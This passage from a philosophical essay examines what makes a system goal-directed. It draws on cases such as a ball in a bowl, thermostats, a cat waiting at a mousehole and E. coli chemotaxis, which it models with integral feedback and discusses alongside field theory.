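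A tree is even more robust. Flint takes its target to be a set of configurations in which it has grown as large as it can. It continues to grow towards that size after losing a branch, and may even sprout a new trunk from a stump. Flint rejects the suggestion that natural selection optimizes the tree. Selection may explain how the tree came to exist, but it doesn't drive its growth from seed to full size. A historical theorist could agree about what drives the growth and still claim that selection makes full size a goal. That claim would need its own argument, because the tree's tendency to recover doesn't depend on it.

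Flint also considers retargetability, which is whether a microscopic change could give a system a different target while leaving it equally robust. A few changes to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different room. With an electronic thermostat, changing one stored number from 20 to 22 is enough. To change where the ball settles, someone would have to tilt or reshape the bowl. But to make a tree grow leaves of another shape, someone would have to alter the genes in all its cells at once. Retargetability therefore separates the thermostat from the ball, but it also ranks the thermostat above the tree. It seems to measure how easily a system can acquire a new target, not how strongly it tends towards the one it has.

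Flint does not claim that the ball has a goal. He reserves the term "goal-directed agent" for a narrower class, which includes a robot that moves a ball to a chosen place but excludes a tree. His definition makes the tendency more precise but does not specify what else a goal requires.

### The ball as a minimal case

McShea, the biologist who developed field theory, says that the ball is goal-directed, though only barely. Mayr had called processes such as a stone falling down a well "teleomatic", meaning that they reach an end simply through the laws of nature, and had distinguished them from processes that a program guides. McShea thinks that the ball seems different from other goal-directed systems mainly because its behaviour is easy to explain. Babcock defends McShea's view by imagining that scientists discover a law that predicts a feeding microbe's movements almost perfectly. The microbe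 would then seem more like a falling stone, but it would behave exactly as before, so the discovery could not take away its goal.

Being predictable does not prevent a thing from having a goal, but that doesn't show that the ball has one. The ball and the microbe may differ in a way that has nothing to do with how well anyone understands them.

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, Nagel has much less reason to fear that the term is superfluous. Every object has a temperature, but it is still useful to know that one is hotter than another. *Defining optimization* similarly lists simple attractors as "boring optimization" because they satisfy most definitions of optimization, though people are usually interested in unusual or impressive cases.

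For this approach to work, the measure has to rank the ball low. Babcock's rule of thumb is that a system with more persistence and plasticity is more goal-directed. If persistence only means how reliably a system returns after a disturbance, the ball ranks very high. It returns after every nudge that doesn't send it over the rim, whereas a cat chasing a mouse often fails. The ball is a minimal case only if the measure also counts the variety of disturbances a system can recover from, as Flint's notion of robustness does. A pencil across its path stops the ball, whereas a cat can go round a chair or wait by a hole.

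Bedau objects that if every equilibrium system were goal-directed, a defective system would be directed to the wrong goal. Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads 6 °C too low, so the heater keeps the room near 26 °C instead of 20 °C. On a purely behavioural account, the thermostat's goal is 26 °C. A defender of that account can accept this and say that the thermostat, like the torpedo that pursued a ferry, is a defective device whose goal differs from its function.

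### Bedau's argument from the good

Bedau thinks systems such as the ball are not goal-directed at all, because their behaviour need not be of value to anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor on a steam engine is good for the people who use the engine, but a marble can roll to the bottom of a bowl without benefiting anyone.

Bedau tests this by adding value without changing the marble's mechanics. In one case, an animal has a marble and bowl inside its body and keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. In another, someone puts the bowl on a surface to find out how steady it is. In both cases the marble and bowl have a function and belong to a goal-directed system. Bedau argues that the complexity of the animal or the person doesn't explain the change, because a solar system with many planets and moons may also contain a simple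 equilibrium system, and neither need have a goal.

Bedau uses "good for" to mean promoting the interests of a thing that has interests of its own, regardless of how much anyone else values it. Water is good for a plant in this sense, though the plant presumably has no attitude to it. A constant flow of water keeps a whirlpool going, but it is not good for the whirlpool, which has no interests. If Bedau is right, a system's causal dynamics are not enough to give it a goal, but it doesn't follow that the system needs a history. What is good for a plant may depend on what the plant is like now, and an identical plant with a different past would seem to need just as much water.

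According to a note in Bedau's paper, the behaviour need not actually be valuable, provided that an appropriate person believed or intended it to be. Without something like this exception, a thermostat in an abandoned house would lose its goal when the last tenant left. But the exception makes the goals of some artefacts depend on the past. The thermostat keeps its goal because of what somebody once intended, while an identical device that came together by accident in an identical empty house has none.

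Animals also sometimes pursue things that are bad for them. A dog may lap up spilled antifreeze because it tastes sweet, and try to get back to the puddle when its owner pulls it away. Drinking the antifreeze seems to be the goal of this behaviour, even though it may kill the dog and benefits nobody. Bedau could reply that seeking sweet things is usually good for dogs. But then the behaviour has its goal because of the value of other behaviour like it, and he would have to explain which other behaviour counts.

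A system-property theorist can best reply by finding a structural difference that Bedau's pendulums don't test. When someone pushes a ball up the side of a bowl, the push itself stores the energy that brings the ball back. Likewise, the temperature difference between two flats drives heat through the wall. In a thermostat, the fall in temperature only changes a signal, which controls heat from another source, such as gas or electricity. We can therefore require that the deviation from the goal control a separate energy supply in a way that reduces the deviation. Rosenblueth and his colleagues had already included most of this condition in 1943, when they limited teleological behaviour to active behaviour under negative feedback.

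None of Bedau's pendulums meets this condition. The waterfall supplies separate energy to the electromagnet, but the bob's position has no effect on the current. Suppose an engineer adds a camera that detects when the bob has strayed and adjusts several magnets to bring it back. It now seems natural to say the device is directed at keeping the bob in the centre, and the engineer made this difference by changing the device's structure. Bedau says in a note that his conclusions extend to accounts based on negative feedback, but his examples give little support for that because they contain no feedback loop.

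The animal with the marble in its body also fits this reply. It can keep its balance only if its nerves register where the marble is and its muscles correct its posture. The solar system in Bedau's answer is complex, but it has no such connection between a deviation and a supply of energy. Value without that connection doesn't seem to be enough, either. If a marble rolls to the bottom of a soup bowl and happens to plug a crack, that is good for the person eating the soup, but the marble was not directed at saving the soup. Bedau claims only that value is necessary, so this example does not refute him, but it does suggest that adding value did not make the difference in his own examples.

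This structural condition faces a problem because some feedback loops occur in nature outside living things. Over hundreds of thousands of years, a warmer climate speeds up the chemical weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and lets more heat escape to space. The Earth's temperature thus affects how much of the sun's energy the planet retains, and the effect tends to reduce the original change. A system-property theorist must either accept that the Earth's climate is goal-directed to some degree or add a further requirement. Bedau can exclude the climate by saying that rocks and air have no interests, but he must then explain what gives a plant interests without simply assuming that the plant has goals.

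## What a cat at an empty mousehole is aiming at

Torpedoes and thermostats respond to something that is there, such as the sound of a ship or the temperature of a room, but a cat crouching at a mousehole may be waiting for a mouse that isn't there. If no mouse comes out, the cat eventually leaves, though most people would still say that it was trying to catch one. The American philosopher Israel Scheffler used this case against Braithwaite's account of purposeful behaviour in his book *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). He had criticized such accounts earlier in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958).

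### Failure and multiple goals

Braithwaite's account depends on whether a system reaches the same end under various conditions. According to Tugby, Scheffler complained that observers can know this only if they have seen similar behaviour succeed before. The philosopher Lowell Nissen later called such accounts "trial and success" theories, because they don't allow for behaviour that never reaches its goal.

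Such behaviour is common. A homing missile may chase a decoy and miss the aircraft. Chemists may search for an element that doesn't exist, so there are no alternative routes to it and no feedback from it. Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves described machines that overshoot every time. If having a goal means reaching it by various routes, it is hard to say how these differ from things with no goal.

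Scheffler considered dropping the requirement of success. The cat can then have a goal, but nothing determines which one, because its crouching fits an attempt to catch a bird as well as an attempt to catch a mouse. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. Tugby supposes that his baby son sometimes cried at night while both parents slept through it, and asks whether the baby wanted milk, play or a cuddle. If a goal consists in a pattern of behaviour, and the pattern fits all three goals equally well, then there is no fact about which of them the baby had.

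Either problem can arise without the other. A machine that always overshoots never reaches its target, but what it is aiming at may still be clear. A cat that catches a mouse may have been after a mouse in particular or any small animal that came out, and catching it doesn't show which.

Defining the cat's goal by its intention to catch a mouse would be circular in the same way as Taylor's appeal to desire.

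### What the cat would have done

Woodfield, who did not himself hold the system-property view, pointed out the obvious repair in 1976. The cat caught nothing, but if a mouse had come out, the cat would have pounced, and if the mouse had dodged, the cat would have chased it. Sommerhoff's directive correlation already contained the idea. Tugby states the repair for the cat roughly as follows:

The cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse that came out of the hole, adjusting its movements as needed.

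This can be true even if no mouse appears. The definition also avoids words such as "goal" and "intention", so a reductionist can use it.

Experimenters can test such claims by changing the conditions. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* recounts Sommerhoff's observation that if a rat has learned the way through a maze to some food, and someone floods the maze and drops the rat at the entrance, it swims to the food box. A rat that had learned only a fixed chain of muscle movements could not do this. The trial also suggests that on the days when the maze was dry, the rat would have swum to the food if the maze had been flooded.

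The definition is too strict in one respect. A machine that overshoots every time would never settle on its target, however often someone tested it, and an old cat with bad eyesight might miss every mouse. A better test is whether the system would correct its course towards the outcome. If someone moves the target to the left, the overshooting machine shifts its swings left too. That shift identifies the target even though the machine never hits it, so counterfactuals do solve the problem of failure for machines like this.

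### Salmon, glass and styrofoam

Philosophers have tried to define dispositions, such as fragility and solubility, in the same way. On the simplest definition, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. From the 1990s onwards, critics collected counterexamples to these definitions. Tugby shows that these counterexamples closely resemble cases that critics of Nagel and Braithwaite had already found for goals.

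One kind of case involves what the philosopher C. B. Martin called a "fink". Martin imagined a live wire attached to a machine that cuts off the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live until then, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. For the cat, Tugby imagines an owner who would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would lose interest in the mouse and would not catch it, yet until the mouse appears, the cat is waiting for one. Nissen had described similar cases in 1981, more than a decade before Martin, including a person who sets out to unlock a door but would give up on seeing an intimidating lock.

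In 1997, David Lewis repaired the definition of dispositions by holding fixed the inner property that produces the effect. A similar definition for the cat would say that the cat would catch a mouse if it kept certain psychological and physical properties for long enough. This excludes the salmon, because the salmon changes the cat. The definition would be circular if one of those properties were still wanting the mouse. But a physiologist could in principle identify them without using the notion of a goal, as whatever state of the cat's brain is now making it crouch.

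Other interference leaves a thing's inner properties unchanged. In Alexander Bird's example, a pile of uranium above its critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods prevent it by absorbing the radiation. Philosophers call the rods an antidote. A clean pane of glass over the mousehole would similarly block the cat, which would pounce exactly as before and hit the glass. Lewis's repair doesn't help, because the cat has kept all its inner properties.

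A counterfactual can also be true of a thing that lacks the corresponding disposition. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish, which isn't fragile, near somebody who hates the noise that styrofoam makes. If anyone struck the dish, this person would come and tear it apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, so it wrongly counts as fragile under the simple definition.

Douglas Ehring gave a similar example in 1984, in which a bird of prey systematically misses its target and generally wounds its prey without killing it. Judging by what the bird does and would do, its goal is to wound, although Ehring stipulates that it is trying to kill. But the example leaves out what the bird does next, and a larger set of counterfactuals that includes this may describe its goal correctly even though a single one does not. If the bird attacks the wounded animal again, or follows it until it weakens, its behaviour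 as a whole is not directed at wounding. If it flies off every time, even when it is hungry and the animal lies helpless, it is much less clear that killing was ever its goal.

Scheffler's best-known objection is that the waiting cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared. The definition therefore seems to imply that the cat had the goal of getting cream, which is not why it was crouching.

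We can also ask what the cat's crouching depends on. If the cat heard scratching behind a second hole, it would probably move and crouch there. If someone blocked the first hole with a brick, the cat would eventually give up waiting, although the brick doesn't affect its chances of getting cream. If someone moved the cream to another shelf in the next room, the cat would stay where it was. Its position depends on where a mouse might come out, not on where the cream is. This test is close to Sommerhoff's requirement that a response match the circumstances, and it also rules out most birds as the cat's goal.

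A cat crouching at an empty mousehole might pounce in the same way on a vole or a clockwork mouse that came out. Where the cat crouches doesn't distinguish waiting for a mouse from waiting for a small moving thing. Perhaps nothing else does either, and the cat's goal is no more precise than that. If the goal is definitely a mouse, some further fact must make it so, and the history of cats is one candidate.

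### "Unless something interferes"

Woodfield considered adding a proviso that no obstacles are present. The cat would then have the goal of catching a mouse if it would catch one unless something interfered. This takes care of the salmon and the glass, but we now need to know what counts as interference. A complete list would include salmon, glass, intimidating locks and indefinitely many other things, so nobody could finish writing it. The alternative is to define an obstacle as anything that would prevent the catch. In that case the proviso says only that the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't. A cushion in front of the hole passes this test as well, since it too would catch the mouse unless something prevented it. (What prevents it is that cushions don't pounce.)

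Tugby thinks that restricting the definition to ideal conditions only hides the problem. He discusses another of Scheffler's animals, a dog in a cave that paws at the door to get out. If it were freezing outside and the door opened, the dog would feel the cold on its nose and decide to stay. Ruling out these conditions as not ideal requires already knowing the dog's goal, because ideal conditions here are those that neither change that goal nor thwart it.

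This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a formula that is true of every goal-directed system and of nothing else, without using words about goals. It is less serious for Nagel's basic idea, which requires a system to compensate for disturbances only within a certain range. For the heated room, that range can be given as a span of outdoor temperatures, without a general theory of obstacles. A zoologist could likewise record that a cat chases a mouse whether the mouse runs left or right, in daylight or at dusk, over carpet or floorboards. This description is incomplete but not trivial, and it is false of the cushion.

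### Inner representations, proportions and powers

One response to these difficulties is to look for the goal inside the system. Fred Adams argued in 1979 that a feedback system receives its signals from an inner representation of the target, not from the target itself. In a thermostat, according to Adams, the representation might be the position of the dial. In the cat, some brain state presumably represents a mouse, and it can do so even when no mouse is present. If this is right, it solves both of Scheffler's problems. Adams's account resembles Okasha's suggestion about what goal-directed processes have in common, and it is quite plausible for cats.

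It is less plausible for thermostats. Tugby reports the objection that a device with nothing like a mind cannot literally represent anything. If Adams meant only that people can read the dial, the thermostat's goal would depend on the people who read it. If he meant that the dial is about 20 °C in the way a thought is about something, he would be explaining goals with a notion that may presuppose them.

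The thermostat with the faulty sensor, which keeps the room near 26 °C while its dial points to 20, is also a problem for the view that a representation determines the goal. If the dial represents 20 °C because that number is printed on it, the goal depends on a label that has no effect on the heater. If the dial represents whatever temperature the heater works towards, the goal determines the representation, so the representation cannot determine the goal.

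A second response is to allow for exceptions and consider how common they are. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed in 2008 that a thing is disposed to do something under given conditions if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the cases where those conditions hold. Tugby considers this one of the more promising recent ideas about dispositions. Manley and Wasserman were not writing about goals, but their idea could be extended to the cat by asking whether it would catch a mouse in a suitable proportion of the cases where a mouse came out. Panes of glass and owners with salmon are rare, so they would barely affect the result.

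The word "suitable" is the difficulty. A cat that catches one mouse in ten is still hunting mice, and Ehring's bird may kill even less often. If a suitable proportion is whatever gives the right answer, the definition is as empty as the one about obstacles. Barbara Vetter has raised a worry about triviality against the original proposal for dispositions. Counting pursuits instead of catches would better accommodate poor hunters. But proportions alone would not distinguish the mouse from the cream, because a hungry cat would go for the cream nearly every time.

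Tugby concludes, more radically, that goal-directedness cannot be reduced to counterfactuals at all. Many philosophers who study dispositions have stopped trying to define them and now treat them as powers, real properties whose nature is to be directed at a certain outcome. A lump of salt has the power to dissolve even if it never gets wet. Tugby proposes that a goal-directed system has a plastic and persistent power. The cat would catch a mouse if one appeared because it has such a power, so the counterfactual follows from the goal rather than constituting it.

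Tugby combines this with Nick Kroll's theory of dispositions, which includes the principle that if a process directed at an end continued without interruption, the end would come about. "Without interruption" closely resembles Woodfield's proviso, but it is less of a problem here because Kroll's principle states what follows from being directed at an end and doesn't define it. Failure is also easy to understand on this view. The salmon changes what the cat is after, whereas the glass only stops it from succeeding. Ehring's bird can have the power to kill, given the right anatomy and psychology, even if something regularly prevents it from killing.

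One of Tugby's reasons for preferring powers is that counterfactuals need something to make them true. If the dog would leave the cave because leaving is its goal, the counterfactual cannot also be what gives it the goal. But a thermostat's machinery and the room already determine what would happen, and the earlier calculation worked without any reference to goals. A dog's nerves and muscles presumably determine what it would do, although this would be much harder to write out. A reductionist can therefore give up on a perfect counterfactual definition and still hold that the machinery is enough.

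Multiple goals remain a problem for the powers theory. Tugby holds that a system's goal is whatever outcome its characteristic powers are directed towards, but a cat has powers to catch mice, catch birds and lap up cream. He distinguishes latent from active goal-directedness, as in a missile in its holding bay and the same missile in flight, so he can say that only the power to catch mice is active at the hole. It is still unclear what makes the crouching an exercise of that power and not of another. The best evidence seems to be that the cat crouches where mice come out, and a system-property theorist can cite that too. Tugby also distinguishes a kind doctor's immediate power to heal from her remote power to murder, which she could exercise only after radical psychological changes. That doesn't help with the cat, which needs no such change to go after cream.

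Critics also find the directedness of powers obscure. Manley and Wasserman complain that Kroll's basic notion is no better understood than the notion of a disposition, and David Armstrong objected that an unexercised power seems to point to something that doesn't exist. Tugby answers that a power is directed at a type of outcome, such as catching a mouse, and that types exist as abstract entities even if nothing of that type ever happens. Explaining a cat's goal this way requires a large metaphysical commitment.

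Impossible goals are a harder case. In another of Ehring's examples, Smith tries to accelerate a spaceship past the speed of light, which nobody has the power to do. Tugby thinks that a type may exist even for a physically impossible outcome, so Smith's behaviour could be directed at that type. He doubts that this works for logically impossible outcomes, such as a proof of a false mathematical conjecture. He concedes that if people can have such a proof as their goal, they may have goals without the corresponding powers.

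All three responses are compatible with a synchronic view of goals. The cat has both its powers and its tendency to catch a certain proportion of mice while it crouches there. An inner representation is also a present property, as long as what it represents doesn't depend on the past. So the failure of the counterfactual definition is not by itself a reason to add natural selection to the account, because the salmon and the glass would stop the cat from catching the mouse whatever the cat's ancestry.

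## Where the goal of a swimming bacterium lies

A cat has a brain, so we might find a state in it that represents a mouse. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a single cell with no nerves, yet it swims towards certain sugars and amino acids and away from some other chemicals. Biologists call this chemotaxis, and they know in detail which proteins produce it and how. That makes it a good case for asking whether a goal lies in the organism, in its surroundings, or in the relation between them.

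### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When all their motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that works like a propeller, and the cell swims fairly straight in what is called a run. When most of the motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a random direction for the next run. The cell can only change how soon it tumbles again, so it cannot steer towards a chemical.

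A bacterium can approach a sugar just by changing when it tumbles. Suppose it swims back and forth along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and each tumble is equally likely to leave it facing either way. If its runs towards the sugar average 1.1 seconds and its runs away average 1 second, then one run in each direction takes 2.1 seconds on average and brings it 2 micrometres closer. It approaches the sugar at just under 1 micrometre per second, although half of its runs lead away from it.

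The timing depends on receptors that bind the attractant, a chemical the bacterium swims towards. An active receptor causes a messenger protein to pick up phosphate and travel to the motors, where it triggers tumbling. Attractant makes the receptors less active, so the cell tumbles less. A run that happens to lead to more attractant therefore tends to last longer.

Without a further mechanism, this would fail in a rich broth, because attractant would keep most receptors inactive and the cell would hardly tumble whichever way it swam. *E. coli* avoids this by adaptation, in which its tumbling rate returns to about the old level after a change, even though the attractant is still there. The enzyme CheR slowly attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the methyl groups, mainly from active receptors. When attractant rises and activity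 drops, CheB removes fewer methyl groups than CheR adds, so methylation increases until the receptors are about as active as before.

### Integral feedback in a toy model

A model with two equations reproduces this behaviour. Let *A* be the activity of the receptors, *m* their methylation and *L* the amount of attractant, all in arbitrary units. Attractant lowers activity and methylation raises it:

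*A* = *m* − *L*, where *m* changes at a rate of 0.1 × (10 − *A*) per second.

If there is no attractant and *m* is 10, then *A* is also 10 and nothing changes. Now *L* jumps from 0 to 4. Activity falls at once to 6, and methylation starts to rise by 0.4 per second. As activity recovers, methylation rises more slowly. After *t* seconds, the gap between *A* and 10 is 4 × e^(−0.1*t*), which gives these values:

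| Seconds after the jump | Methylation *m* | Activity *A* | Gap from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 13.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 13.8 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

In the end *m* reaches 14 and *A* returns to 10. If someone then removed the attractant, *A* would jump to 14, the cell would tumble a lot, and *m* would fall back to 10.

Engineers call this integral feedback, because the correction depends on the error added up over time. The thermostat in the earlier calculation never quite brought the room to 20 °C, but methylation can remove the error completely. The methylation level stays at 14 after the error has gone, because it has accumulated the effects of all the earlier errors.

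The same model shows how adaptation helps the bacterium navigate. Suppose the cell swims up a gradient, so that *L* rises by 0.1 per second. Methylation has to rise at the same rate to keep up, which requires a gap of 1, so activity settles at 9. If the cell swims down the gradient at the same speed, activity settles at 11. These values are the same whether *L* is near 5 or near 500, so activity depends on how fast the attractant is changing and not on how much of it there is. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* explains that integral feedback works as a differentiator combined with a filter that smooths out rapid fluctuations.

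The receptors and their enzymes meet Nagel's conditions by themselves, because they bring activity back to 10 after a wide range of disturbances. But the bacterium cannot be swimming towards an activity of 10, since its receptors reach that level in plain water as well as in syrup. Swimming involves another feedback loop, which passes through the water. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that each change of direction affects what the cell will sense next. In the toy model, the bacterium's runs are longer on the way up the gradient because activity is then below 10. Methylation keeps raising activity back towards 10 while swimming further up the gradient keeps lowering it.

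Okasha suggests that goal-directed processes have an inner state representing their end. The bacterium is a difficult case for this suggestion, because the reference value in the model represents neither sugar nor the place where sugar is most concentrated. One could say that the cell's whole response to rising attractant represents its goal, but calling the response a representation would add little to a description of what the cell tends to do.

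### How the tendency survives changes in the cell

Methylation could also cancel the effect of attractant without any feedback. In the toy model, this would happen if *m* always equaled 10 + *L*. But if a mutation made *m* rise by only 0.9 for each unit of attractant, activity would be 9.6 when *L* is 4 and 5 when *L* is 50. With integral feedback, a mutation that halved the rate from 0.1 to 0.05 would make recovery take twice as long, but activity would still return to 10.

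Earlier models of chemotaxis had relied on finely tuned values. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that does not need them. In its simplest form, CheR works at full capacity and adds methyl groups at a constant rate *V*ᵣ, while CheB removes them at a rate of *V*ᵦ × *A*/(*K* + *A*), where *K* is a constant. Methylation stops changing when the two rates are equal, which happens when

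*A* = *K* × *V*ᵣ/(*V*ᵦ − *V*ᵣ).

The amount of attractant does not appear in this formula, so the resting activity is the same at every concentration. If *K* is 10, *V*ᵣ is 1 and *V*ᵦ is 2, the resting activity is 10. If the cell makes twice as much CheB, *V*ᵦ becomes 4 and the resting activity falls to about 3.3.

Barkai and Leibler then simulated a much more detailed model of the network. They made 6,157 versions by randomly changing its reaction rates and protein concentrations, exposed each version to a large dose of attractant, and measured how completely and how quickly activity recovered. When they raised or lowered every parameter by a factor of two, more than 80 per cent of the versions still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. Recovery time, about ten minutes in the original model, varied widely.

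These were simulations, but Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, found the same pattern in living *E. coli*. When they systematically changed the concentrations of the network's proteins, the bacteria's steady behaviour and the time they took to adapt to attractant varied strongly, but the precision of adaptation did not. Genetically identical bacteria also differ in how often they tumble and how long they take to adapt. Barkai and Leibler attribute this to chance variation in proteins of which each cell has few copies, such as CheR, which they set at 200 copies in the detailed model.

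Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral feedback as part of its structure. They also argued that any system needs some form of it for adaptation that is both robust and perfect. The version with *m* = 10 + *L* adapts perfectly without feedback, but only until something changes its values, so its adaptation isn't robust. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation*, perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and a close approximation might be good enough for a living cell.

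If Yi and colleagues are right, any cell that adapts perfectly, and keeps doing so when its proteins vary, must contain integral feedback. A biologist can therefore infer the feedback from the cell's behavior without knowing anything about its ancestors, and the inference would hold even for a cell that had come together by accident. Barkai and Leibler suggest that a robust network has an evolutionary advantage because it tolerates mutations. That may explain why bacteria have such networks, but a network adapts because of how its parts affect one another now.

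### Attractant or food

In nature, attractants usually lead *E. coli* to food, so an observer watching a bacterium climb a sugar gradient cannot tell whether it is after the attractant or the food. In 1969 the American biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolize, and so cannot use for energy or building material. It also fails to approach some chemicals that it metabolizes well, and some mutants no longer approach a particular chemical even though they still metabolize it normally. Adler concluded that the bacteria detect the attractants themselves, not any benefit from using them.

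If a drop of water has a useless attractant at its left edge and, at its right edge, a nutrient for which the bacterium has no receptor, the bacterium will gradually move left. Moving the attractant to the top of the drop will change the bacterium's course, but moving the nutrient won't. The attractant is the goal by the test that distinguished the cat's mouse from the bowl of cream. The system-property account therefore implies that a bacterium which reaches the attractant and starves there has achieved its goal.

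On the historical account, the bacterium has made a mistake. Selection presumably favoured the receptors because they led earlier bacteria to food, so finding food is the selected effect of chemotaxis. Something does seem to have gone wrong for the starving bacterium, and the historical account explains what. But a system-property theorist can agree that chemotaxis has failed to perform its function. As with the plankton, the function of chemotaxis may be to find food while the goal of the swimming is the attractant. A historical theorist needs a further argument to show that food is also the goal.

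An account that refers only to the present can also imply that the bacterium's goal is food. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who explain purposes by the way organisms maintain themselves, define a taxis as a movement triggered by a feature of the environment whose presence "has some relevance for [the organism's] self-maintenance". The useless attractant in Adler's case has no such relevance, yet the bacteria move towards it just as they move towards food. This is as awkward for Moreno and Mossio's account as the dog that laps up antifreeze is for Bedau's.

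An experiment could support the view that food is the goal without relying on history or value. Suppose a bacterium lingered near any attractant for a while, then left if its energy supply was running down and stayed if it was not. Its movements would then depend on whether it was being fed, and a system-property theorist would have good reason to say it was seeking food. The answer may differ between species. According to *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* (Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues, 2011), most bacteria have more complex chemotaxis pathways than *E. coli*.

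Even "attractant" may be too specific, because the receptor responds to any molecule that fits it well enough, just as the cat might pounce on a clockwork mouse. Calling the goal "whatever activates this response" would poorly describe where the bacterium goes, since the attractant is out in the water and the bacterium can get closer to it by various routes. Judging by its present behaviour, "higher concentrations of molecules that fit this receptor" seems about as precise a description of the goal as we can give.

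### Field theory

On all of these answers, the goal lies in the bacterium, in its ancestry or in what is good for it. McShea's field theory, which he later defended with Babcock, gives the main role to the gradient. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) distinguish three levels. The middle level is the thing whose behaviour we want to explain, such as the bacterium. The level below contains its mechanisms, including receptors, enzymes and flagella. The level above is a field, which can be any larger physical structure that surrounds the thing and consistently directs it.

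The gradient explains the bacterium's persistence and plasticity because it surrounds the bacterium. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) describes how a bacterium constantly strays from a straight path, partly because water resists its movement and partly because its means of climbing is imperfect. But wherever it ends up, it is still in the gradient, unless it has strayed out of it altogether. For the same reason, the bacterium can enter the gradient at any point and start to climb.

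Babcock and McShea argue that mechanisms cannot provide the direction because they contain no information about where the goal is. A complete description of a bacterium's receptors and flagella would not reveal which way the nearest sugar lies. Their clearest evidence comes from dung beetles. A beetle that has collected a ball of dung rolls it away from the pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. Some species navigate at night by the Milky Way. When experimenters fixed small shields to the beetles' heads to block their view of the sky, the beetles became disoriented and could not keep to a straight line, although their nerves and muscles still worked.

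A field is outside the thing it guides, but it may be inside an organism. In an early fruit fly embryo, for example, gradients of messenger RNA run from end to end and guide the body's division into segments. The cells make these molecules, but each cell responds to a gradient far larger than itself. The biologist Michael Levin describes experiments in which researchers cut off a flatworm's head and tail and altered the electrical state of what remained. The worm grew a head at each end, and did so again after later cuts, although its genes had not changed. For Babcock and McShea, this shows that the regrowth is guided by a field that is outside the cells but inside the worm.

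The theory's notion of a field is very broad. Herds of caribou migrate partly to get away from mosquitoes. Babcock and McShea treat the mosquitoes together as a field, since the herd is within their population and moves to where they are less dense. They acknowledge that critics may find this too permissive, and reply that the concept of a mechanism is no stricter. That is a reasonable defence, but a notion this broad makes it easier to find a field for every goal. The theory is most useful when it leads researchers to look for a particular field and test whether removing it disorients the animal.

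It is less clear how much field theory claims. *An externalist teleology* (Babcock and McShea 2021) presents it as a record of a regularity, that larger structures seem to guide goal-directed things, and does not offer necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness. Their 2023 paper makes the stronger claim that fields are necessary, though not sufficient. If fields are necessary, a system's own organization is never enough to make it goal-directed.

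### What the bacterium contributes

A bacterium's mechanisms do not contain the location of the sugar, but they determine how it responds to a sugar gradient. A pollen grain in the same gradient drifts at random. *E. coli* swims up a gradient of an attractant and down a gradient of a repellent, and its direction depends on how its receptors affect its motors, not on the shape of the gradient.

Babcock and McShea discuss a hypothetical organism that moves towards light when it is young and away from light when it is older, because a gene has switched. They argue that there are probably two goal-directed systems here. The light, rather than the gene, guides the organism's movement, while a field inside the organism probably guides the switching of the gene.

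This reply may well be correct about the gene, but it does not show that light alone directs the organism. The same lamp in the same place attracts the young organism and repels the old one. The light indicates where the lamp is, and the organism's internal state determines whether it approaches. If having a goal includes approaching some things and avoiding others, the internal state contributes at least as much to the goal as the light does.

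Suppose two thermostats are in the same room at 17 °C, one set to 20 °C and the other to 15 °C. Both sensors are exposed to the same air, but only the first thermostat turns on its heater. Babcock and McShea hold that the source of guidance must have access to information about the goal. In this room, only the thermostats' settings contain that information. The air provides the present temperature, which the thermostats also need.

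Field theory also counts too many movements as goal-directed. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea compare two people moving away from a beach. One is swimming out to sea to get away from noisy children. The other is trying to swim back, but a strong current is carrying her out. They say both movements are goal-directed, but only the first swimmer acts as an agent, because her own wants control where she goes. But most people would say the second swimmer's goal is the beach. She is swimming against the current, and if it changed direction, she would change hers to keep heading for land.

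The current supplies the force that moves her, as gravity does for the ball in the bowl. Babcock and McShea explain the difference between the ball and an animal by how many levels of fields and mechanisms are nested inside each. But the structural condition that separated the ball from the thermostat also separates the ball from the bacterium, and applying it doesn't require counting levels. Sugar changes a signal that controls motors running on the cell's own energy; it does not pull the bacterium through the water.

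The two views disagree most directly about a bacterium in a drop of water where every chemical is evenly spread. It still runs and tumbles, but not in any overall direction. According to Babcock and McShea, this bacterium has more agency than one in a gradient because nothing outside it restricts where it goes, but it will eventually starve because no field directs it towards food. A system-property theorist can reply that the bacterium still has its tendency to climb gradients but has no gradient to climb, just as a person who is warm still has a tendency to shiver when cold. If a sugar crystal dissolves at one side of the drop, the bacterium will start moving towards it and a pollen grain will not, so the two must have differed before the sugar was added.

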